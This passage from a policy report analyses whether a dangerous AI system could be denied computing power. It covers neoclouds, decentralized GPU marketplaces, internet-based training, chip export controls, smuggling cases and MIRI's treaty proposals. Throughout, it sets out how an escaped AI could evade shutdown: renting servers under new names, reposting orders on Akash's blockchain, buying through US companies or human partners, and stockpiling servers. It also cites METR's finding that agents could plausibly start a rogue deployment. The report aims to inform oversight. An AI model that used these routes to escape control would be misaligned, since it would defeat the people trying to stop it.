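Providers also vary in quality. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* recommends 37 of 85 providers, and 19 of those are in its lowest recommended grade, often because of inconsistent support or weak networking. These faults matter a lot to a company linking hundreds of servers to train a model, but much less to somebody who needs one working server.

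The small clouds also spread AI compute across more legal systems. Nvidia made 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its name for projects meant to give countries other than the United States their own AI capacity. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of demand. Corporations usually own these projects, even when governments promote them. In China, Alibaba has 4% of the world cloud market, and six other Chinese companies have around 1% each. A US government order to close an AI system's accounts would not bind these Chinese companies.

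Leading developers have begun to use the neoclouds heavily. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale, a British company, and $35 billion to Lambda, an American one (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). Any data centres that Nscale runs for Anthropic outside the United States might be beyond the reach of a US order, so a joint shutoff could need at least one other government's cooperation.

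Gibson adds that neoclouds are growing quickly but are short of cash. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described investors' worries in October about how much these companies had borrowed. A neocloud that has borrowed billions to serve one developer has even more reason than Amazon to keep that developer's account open, because it may not survive losing the account.

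Synergy's chief analyst expects some of the newcomers to merge, which would leave fewer companies to contact in an emergency. Bankruptcies could have the opposite effect if creditors sold the chips to many small buyers.

### Marketplaces for other people's chips

A decentralized compute network lets independent owners rent out their machines through a shared marketplace. Some owners are data centres with hundreds of good GPUs, and others are individuals with a gaming computer.

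| | Vast.ai | io.net | Akash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Owners set prices and customers choose from a list | Customers choose a type of machine and the company's software finds it | Customers post an order and owners bid for it |
| Payment | Credit bought in advance, by card or cryptocurrency | Card or cryptocurrency | A deposit, paid out gradually as the job runs |
| Who can remove a customer | The company | The company | Each owner, from its own machines only |

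Vast.ai and io.net are businesses that the police can contact. If the police convinced Vast.ai that one of its customers was a dangerous AI system, the company could close the account much as AWS would. The owner of a machine can also unplug it, whatever the marketplace decides.

Customers are harder to cut off on Akash because it records orders, bids and payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. An owner who ends a rental can't stop the customer from posting the same order again and accepting another bid. The operators of the ledger's computers could in principle refuse the customer's transactions, but they would all have to keep doing so, and the customer could open a new cryptocurrency wallet in seconds.

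An AI system would take a risk by using a stranger's machine, because the owner controls the hardware and may be able to copy the weights, alter the software or turn the machine off.

These networks have also advertised far more hardware than customers could use. io.net was preparing to issue its own cryptocurrency in April 2024 and promised some to people who connected GPUs. Many responded by registering fake GPUs. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, described a spike of about 1.8 million fake devices trying to join, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

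io.net had reported more than half a million nodes on its network. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reported that io.net said it had verified 120,000 after tests, but critics doubted that figure as well. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reported that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Some of the lost connections belonged to genuine machines whose owners had not yet restarted and updated their software.

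io.net found a simple way to expose the fakes, which was to send them demanding jobs. A device with no processor behind it couldn't finish and got banned, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. The episode is two and a half years old and says little about how many GPUs io.net has today. It does show that anyone estimating a network's capacity should count completed jobs rather than connected devices.

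### Running a large model on one server

A model's weights need memory equal to the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the file) multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters stored at four bits each needs four trillion bits, which is 500 gigabytes (GB) at eight bits per byte.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, and a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB. The weights fit, leaving 140 GB for the intermediate results of conversations in progress. Storing each parameter at higher precision takes more memory.

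| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips needed | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

Cutting a model's weights to four bits each usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but lets an operator run it on one server, which rents for about $384 a day. Any neocloud with a spare server could supply one, as could some of the owners on the decentralized networks.

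Home computers are much less suitable. A good gaming card might have 24 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 21 cards. If each card were in a separate home, it would hold a slice of the model and pass its results to the next over the internet. At 50 milliseconds per handover, the model would take about a second to produce each token (a word or part of a word). An answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than 17 minutes.

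That is too slow for most hacking or conversation, although a chain of machines can work on many answers at once. The start-up Prime Intellect used such chains in the SYNTHETIC-2 project to generate training data, a task for which no single answer had to arrive quickly.

### Training over the internet

Training is harder to spread out because the chips must keep their copies of the weights in sync. Usually, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the weights should change, and the groups combine their changes before the next step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compare the connections that can carry this data in *Agora*. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links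 between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a large model if the computers shared every update over home internet connections. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sharing each update would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

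Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with the others, which cuts traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also send just the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then needed only 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold.

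The table compares four runs. A common rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text.

| Run | Model and training text | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion parameters, further training of an existing model | More than 800 nodes | Not comparable |
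| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants at once, with at least eight B200s each | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these, but training it took only about 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP that the US set as a reporting threshold in 2023. It scored roughly the same as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released that year. The run was still a big advance in one respect, because anyone with suitable hardware could join, whereas Prime Intellect chose the participants in INTELLECT-1. At least 70 participants took part in training Covenant-72B over the whole run.

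The Pluralis-8B run, which Avraham and colleagues describe, came closer to using spare computers in people's homes. Each participant held only one slice of the model, so a consumer graphics card could contribute without storing the whole model. The run lasted 40 days and produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have.

INTELLECT-2 may be the most relevant example for an AI system that has escaped its developer. Prime Intellect took a finished model and improved its reasoning by having it attempt problems many times, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computing went into the attempts, which separate machines can make without communicating with each other. Somebody with a copy of a strong model could therefore improve it on scattered hardware without training a new one from scratch. But Prime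 Intellect used a central cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that it preferred centralised hardware when it could get it.

Epoch AI expects decentralized training to keep growing. The compute used in the largest decentralized runs has increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for leading models has grown about 5-fold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs were a thousand times smaller than the training runs for models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

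Epoch AI thinks decentralized training networks probably won't reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. It looks at two earlier projects that persuaded many people to contribute hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about what GPT-4's training took. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

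Sharing updates less often also wastes some computing power, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality. A company that can afford a proper data centre has little reason to spread training across so many sites.

Large companies may still spread a training run over several of their own sites, mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects. The difference is important for a shutoff because one company would own or rent all twelve sites and could stop the run with a single decision.

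### What a banned system could find elsewhere

How much the smaller providers weaken an account closure depends on how much hardware the system needs. The neoclouds are too small to replace the computing power of a developer the size of OpenAI, which used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave had 852,000, and if an estimate CoreWeave cited is right, the next 15 American and European neoclouds had fewer than that combined. All 16 companies together would then have had less computing power than OpenAI was using, and OpenAI was already one of CoreWeave's biggest customers.

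At the other extreme, suppose a single copy of a model applies to all 209 providers that SemiAnalysis tracked, and each independently has a 99% chance of turning it away. There is still an 88% chance that at least one accepts it. A warning shared among providers would lower those odds, but many small providers check customers only lightly, and a copy can apply again under another name. Closing its accounts may therefore interrupt the copy repeatedly without stopping it from finding another provider.

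A group of 10,000 agents would fall in between. If it needed accelerators at the same rate as the agent service in the earlier example, which ran 400 agents on 64 accelerators, it would need 1,600 of them, or 200 servers. The small clouds have that many, although finding them available at short notice could be difficult. The rent would be $76,800 a day, or $28 million a year. The group would need a large income or a lot of stolen money, and each extra account would give somebody another chance to notice the group.

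Small providers make it unrealistic to promise that an AI system will have no computing power after the large clouds close its accounts. They are much less of an obstacle to limiting the system's scale. That limit helps more against a system that needs thousands of agents to do serious harm than against one that could do it with a single copy.

### Landlords, payments and networks

Small clouds depend on other companies, some of which could step in if a provider refused to act. Most neoclouds don't own their buildings. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CoreWeave operated from 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them, and that many of the industry's landlords used to mine bitcoin. A landlord might be able to cut the power to a hall of servers, but it usually doesn't know which customer is using which machine, and cutting the power could breach its lease.

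Card networks and banks can target a single customer by refusing its payments, and the customer eventually loses any server it pays for through them. This can be slow, because an account with $10,000 of prepaid credit could keep an eight-chip server for 26 days. Paying in cryptocurrency avoids the banks, but the companies that issue dollar-linked coins such as USDC can freeze the coins in a particular wallet, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

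Network companies can disconnect a provider entirely, as two of them did to McColo in 2008. Even projects that call themselves decentralized tend to rely on a few ordinary internet businesses. io.net moved its website to the cloud company DigitalOcean in 2024. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large internet company. Cloudflare could have halted the run until the participants rewrote the software to use another service.

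Pluralis-8B used a central program called the Authorizer to admit each new machine. During the 40 days, machines left the run 607 times and joined it 669 times. If Pluralis, the company behind the project, had switched off the Authorizer, the run would have kept losing about 15 machines a day without replacing them. But Avraham and colleagues say the training software can work without the Authorizer, so determined participants could have started again without Pluralis.

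## Who can halt the supply of AI chips, and how well have past halts worked?

Amazon, CoreWeave and the individual owners on Vast.ai nearly all depend on the same few factories for their AI chips. If those factories stopped, every provider would soon stop growing, including those that would never close a customer's account, though chips already in production would keep arriving for months. Since 2018 governments have cut off chip supplies to several companies and to China. Sudden halts against one company did severe damage within weeks, while slower ones gave buyers time to stockpile and smugglers time to organise.

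### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip usually starts as a blank silicon wafer in one of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Lithography machines print the circuits onto the wafer with light, layer by layer, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. After three or four months of processing, TSMC cuts the wafer into separate processors. In a step called advanced packaging, it then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other companies build the finished packages into servers.

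The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which the researchers think only two or three plants can run.

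The delays in the table are rough estimates. They assume one or two months for packaging and testing, and one to three months for building, delivering and installing the servers.

| Step | Who could stop it | Share | Delay before fewer chips reach data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, or the Dutch government | All | A year or more, and only growth slows |
| Processors | TSMC, or Taiwan's government | About 90% of the most advanced | 5 to 9 months if TSMC starts no new wafers |
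| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all between them; SK Hynix sold over half in 2025 | 2 to 5 months, plus any stocks |
| Packaging | Chiefly TSMC | Most | 2 to 5 months if TSMC starts no new packages |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, or the US government | Nvidia has well over half | 1 to 3 months |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro and others | Foxconn has claimed about 40% | Weeks |

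ASML has the most complete monopoly, but a halt there would take the longest to work. TSMC could keep using the machines it already has, at least until they needed parts or servicing that ASML refused to supply. A new machine takes about half a year to install and prepare, so missed deliveries would barely affect TSMC's production at first.

Stopping the last steps would work faster but involve more companies. Nvidia could stop its own sales within days, but Google and Amazon would still receive the chips they design for themselves. TSMC makes chips for all three. If it started no new wafers and also held back finished packages, deliveries of nearly every leading design outside China would stop in one to three months. It could keep making phone processors, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM.

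### Licences, lists and foreign factories

Chip companies can stop selling without a government order, as Nvidia did in November 2026 when it ended shipments to China that its US licences still allowed. But governments have caused most halts, and the United States has the widest legal powers.

A licence requirement bars companies from sending certain chips to certain places or buyers without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve applications by default, refuse them by default or judge them case by case. It can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect.

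The Entity List names particular companies and organisations. Suppliers need a licence to sell them most goods that US export law covers. A denial order bans the trade outright.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology. US law can cover a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if it never enters the United States, because TSMC's factories use American equipment. A company that broke the rule would risk losing that equipment. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips in its November 2026 regulations, according to Morrison Foerster.

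Export law mostly controls sales and transfers, so it usually has little effect on chips a buyer already has. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing advanced chips until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the permission included chips that had arrived without a valid licence.

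### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shows how fast a complete halt can work. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE had earlier admitted illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and Commerce said the company had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE relied on American chips and software and had no time to find replacements. Within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

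President Trump soon said he wanted to help ZTE return to business. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board. The company lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) that year. The halt worked, but it lasted only three months because the US government changed its mind.

Huawei had much more warning. The US government put it on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut off many American parts but left TSMC free to make the processors Huawei designed. Huawei stockpiled, and its inventories grew 73% in 2019 to 167 billion yuan, about $24 billion. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips Huawei designed, but gave manufacturers 120 days to finish orders already in production. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, 16 months after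 the first restrictions.

The stockpile only delayed the damage. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, partly because it sold its Honor brand. The company later returned to making advanced phones, using processors made in China.

An AI system might not need 16 months of warning to stockpile hardware. Huawei had to store enough parts for hundreds of millions of products, while the group of 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need only 200 servers. A company acting for the system could buy those in one order.

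### Four years of controls on China

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell just outside the rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to those chips a year later, in rules that took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023). Nvidia then designed another permitted chip, the H20.

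Chinese developers still get AI chips despite the controls, but fewer than they need. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia chips Chinese companies had bought or smuggled by the end of 2025 made up 3.5% to 10% of the AI compute sold worldwide. These companies also rent chips abroad. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

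US policy on the permitted chips has been unstable. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. In July the government said it would allow sales after all. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for exporting the H200 to China in January. The bureau (BIS) moved from refusing applications by default to judging each one. Exporters had to certify that they would ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers, and that the sales would not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed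 to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

By then the main obstacle was China's own government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

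By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips had about a third of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then said on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

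Washington, Beijing and Nvidia each blocked sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China within a 20-month period. Any one of them can therefore start a halt without the others' agreement. Keeping a halt in place is harder, since Washington's ban on one of those chips, the H20, lasted only three months, and a halt against a dangerous AI system might have to last for years.

### A halt by the other side

Governments can also halt chip supplies at a production step they do not seem to dominate. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers over the company because it feared the owner would move technology and production to China. Four days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its products.

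Honda stopped production at a car factory in Mexico on October 28, 24 days after the ban. Other carmakers warned they might have to do the same. China began to grant exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

Nexperia's European factories kept making wafers, but customers could not use them without the packaging done in China. AI chips also have to be packaged before they can be used. A government that halts supply also risks retaliation from countries that control other steps in production. Car factories stopped quickly because they need new chips every day, but a data centre would keep running through a halt of the same length because it does not need a daily supply.

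### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The most detailed public estimate for 2024 is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, but the estimates of that share range from 1% to 40%.

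CNAS got these figures by simulating two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, buy large orders directly from manufacturers and divert some of the chips. CNAS based the inputs on reported cases where it could, but the reports were incomplete and some may have been wrong. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s.

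The smuggling trade seems to have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) had guessed that only hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would get through in 2023. Enforcement did not keep up. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Prosecutors have since brought larger cases. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven defendants and about $974 million of hardware in four other cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. In October the Department of Justice announced charges against a technology company's owner who allegedly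 used false paperwork and sent servers through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

The five cases total about $3.5 billion. In one deal that CNAS describes, servers with 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $3.5 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, half of CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone. Newer chips cost more, so the cases probably involved fewer. Either the police have found only a small part of the trade or the median estimate is too high.

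EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the alleged smugglers fooled inspectors. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real ones had already gone to China. That December, the night before a Commerce Department inspection, a broker and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them between machines. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

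Gregory Allen had already told Congress in 2025 about smugglers who used this trick, copying the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China onto other machines. An inspector who checks only that the numbers match can therefore miss a diversion. Running a demanding job on a sample of the servers would have exposed the dummies, much as io.net exposed its fake GPUs.

A leak of 10,000 chips, CNAS's lowest estimate, would make little difference to China's biggest developers, but it would be serious if the buyer were an AI system. The chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each able to run a copy of a large model.

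### Finding the buyer

BIS can use the Entity List against ZTE or Huawei because it knows their names. If investigators traced a dangerous AI system to a particular company, BIS could list that company, and law-abiding suppliers would stop selling to it. But the system could keep buying chips through a second company or a human partner, just as it could rent servers under another name.

Current US rules sort buyers mainly by country, which would not help keep chips from an AI system. To reduce smuggling, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. An AI system that bought through an American company might therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian university could. Smugglers may already know about this gap. Deccan Chronicle's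 *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

US rules also require chip manufacturers to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data centre chips unless the designer is an approved company or there is evidence to the contrary. The rule followed TSMC's discovery in 2024 that processors it had made for another customer had apparently ended up in Huawei's AI chips, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. But these checks concern who designed a chip, so they wouldn't stop an AI system from buying standard Nvidia servers. TSMC doesn't know who will eventually use each chip.

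Governments have two ways to deny chips to an AI system they can't identify. They can stop supplies to everyone, or supply only buyers who let inspectors see how they use the chips. MIRI has proposed both.

### MIRI's two designs

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty, led by the United States and China and based on inspection, to prevent anyone from training a superintelligent AI. Member states would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, register them and bring them into declared, monitored sites. An owner could keep a large data centre where it was but might have to move a smaller group of chips into a shared one. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could hide a chip by reporting it as scrap.

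Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. They would monitor the making of high-bandwidth memory and processors, as well as packaging, testing and server assembly. A factory that could not or would not accept this monitoring would have to stop making AI chips until it did. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, and could cap the number made each year.

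The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built a chip factory and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for many more. Both leading members would have to approve any sale of the equipment.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The limit also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

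The limit makes sense for training, since sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the size of training run the treaty would ban. But like the training thresholds proposed for cloud customers, it would miss a finished model running on one eight-chip server. It would also miss many such servers if investigators didn't notice that they were working together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that stopping an existing dangerous model would take more invasive controls. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to need such controls. A few months later, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which makes that position harder to defend.

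MIRI's other design, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls a "Chip Production Moratorium", stops production altogether. Nobody would have to sort customers or inspect what they were doing. Rival governments could use satellite images and measurements of electricity use to check that factories had closed. The paper rates these methods as technically ready, but rates factory inspections, which the treaty would need, as requiring significant further work.

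The paper suggests that one state might impose a moratorium alone, without a treaty, as a last resort, and that this possibility might push rivals to cooperate. The United States could try this through the foreign direct product rule, because TSMC depends on American equipment, but it would have much less power over China's own chipmakers.

A moratorium would be very expensive. Nvidia alone had revenue of more than $200 billion in the year to January 2026. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on data centres to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, and that rule affects only part of its sales. A moratorium would end all of them, and hospitals and universities would also lose access to new AI chips. Scher and colleagues treat a total ban as the fallback if monitoring proves infeasible, because it would give up the benefits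 of chips that people could have used safely. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty.

A moratorium would leave every existing chip in place, so its value depends heavily on when it starts. The 2025 paper cites a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, waiting two years to stop production would leave ten times as much computing power installed as stopping at once.

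## How much could AI systems do on the chips already installed?

A halt in chip supplies would badly set back a developer that expected to triple its computing power next year. But an AI system that already has enough chips to run on would lose computing power only as its hardware failed.

### What is installed, and who uses it

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates deliveries by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company results, analysts' figures and press reports. It then converts them into H100-equivalents. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least certain for Amazon. The totals include chips that owners have since retired, but the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small share of the total.

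Some of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. If deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, the compute in operation would still have grown by 25% to 67% as owners installed the chips they already had. Nvidia's unsold stock, which Epoch AI leaves out of its count, could have added more.

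Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though the pace has slowed. The amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, it estimates. The total tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. If 2.5 times as many are added in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. Halting chip supplies in December 2026 would then leave well over twice as much compute in the world as halting them a year earlier.

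Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large data centres in July, some working and some under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. After a halt, the owners of the unfinished sites would have buildings and power but no new chips.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. So the US government has legal authority over most of the hardware that a halt in chip supplies would leave running, and could try to control how its owners use it.

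The leading laboratories use less of the stock than their fame suggests. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
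| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, between 38% and 51% of the compute then running. The other chips were used to choose advertisements and videos for social media, generate images, run openly released models and do many other jobs. After a halt, a laboratory could try to get some of them.

### What a halt takes away

The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A halt to chip supplies would leave the compute already installed in place. If compute would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, the world would have 38% as much as it would have had without the halt after one year, and 15% after two. If growth would have slowed to 2.3-fold a year anyway, the figures would be 43% and 19%.

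A halt would leave capacity for running agents further below its previous trend. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a chip running an agent also spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and newer chips have improved faster at this than at arithmetic. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a halt would leave 22% of the expected capacity after one year and 5% after two.

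A halt in chip deliveries caps the world's total compute, but a single company could still grow for a while by renting chips away from other users. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, it could in principle have quadrupled its compute once more this way, to about seven million H100-equivalents. Quadrupling again would have required 28 million, more than the world had.

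Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were renting heavily and supply was still growing. With no new chips, the price would probably rise much more. The richest developers would outbid universities and small companies, so a halt in chip supplies could leave the most capable models with a larger share of the world's compute than before.

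### What the chips can already do

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the installed chips could produce. The estimate assumes that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, runs on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips had about 40% of the world's AI compute.

The calculation treats each request in two stages. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to fetch its weights and its record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed is the limit. A server can do some of the reading for one group of users while it writes for another, which keeps both the arithmetic units and the memory busy. Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs,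 and in its worked example this lowered the speeds by about a third.

The installed chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, but only about 500 million for long requests, with 128,000 tokens to read. Agents tend to make long requests because their requests include a record of everything they have done so far.

Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 500 million tokens a second is enough for about 14 million agents at once, using less than half of the compute that existed a year ago. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would use less than a thousandth of this capacity. These chips are already in use for other work, and nobody could switch them all to agents overnight. But it would still be physically possible to run millions of agents if the supply of new chips stopped.

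### Getting more from the same chips

Software improves even when hardware doesn't. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the same chips can do three times as much after one year and nine times as much after two. The table combines this software improvement with hardware growth of 2.6-fold a year, where 1 is the amount of work the chips could do on the day of the halt.

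| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, software improves threefold a year | 7.8 | 61 |
| Halt, software improves threefold a year | 3 | 9 |
| Halt, software slows to 1.5-fold a year | 1.5 | 2.25 |
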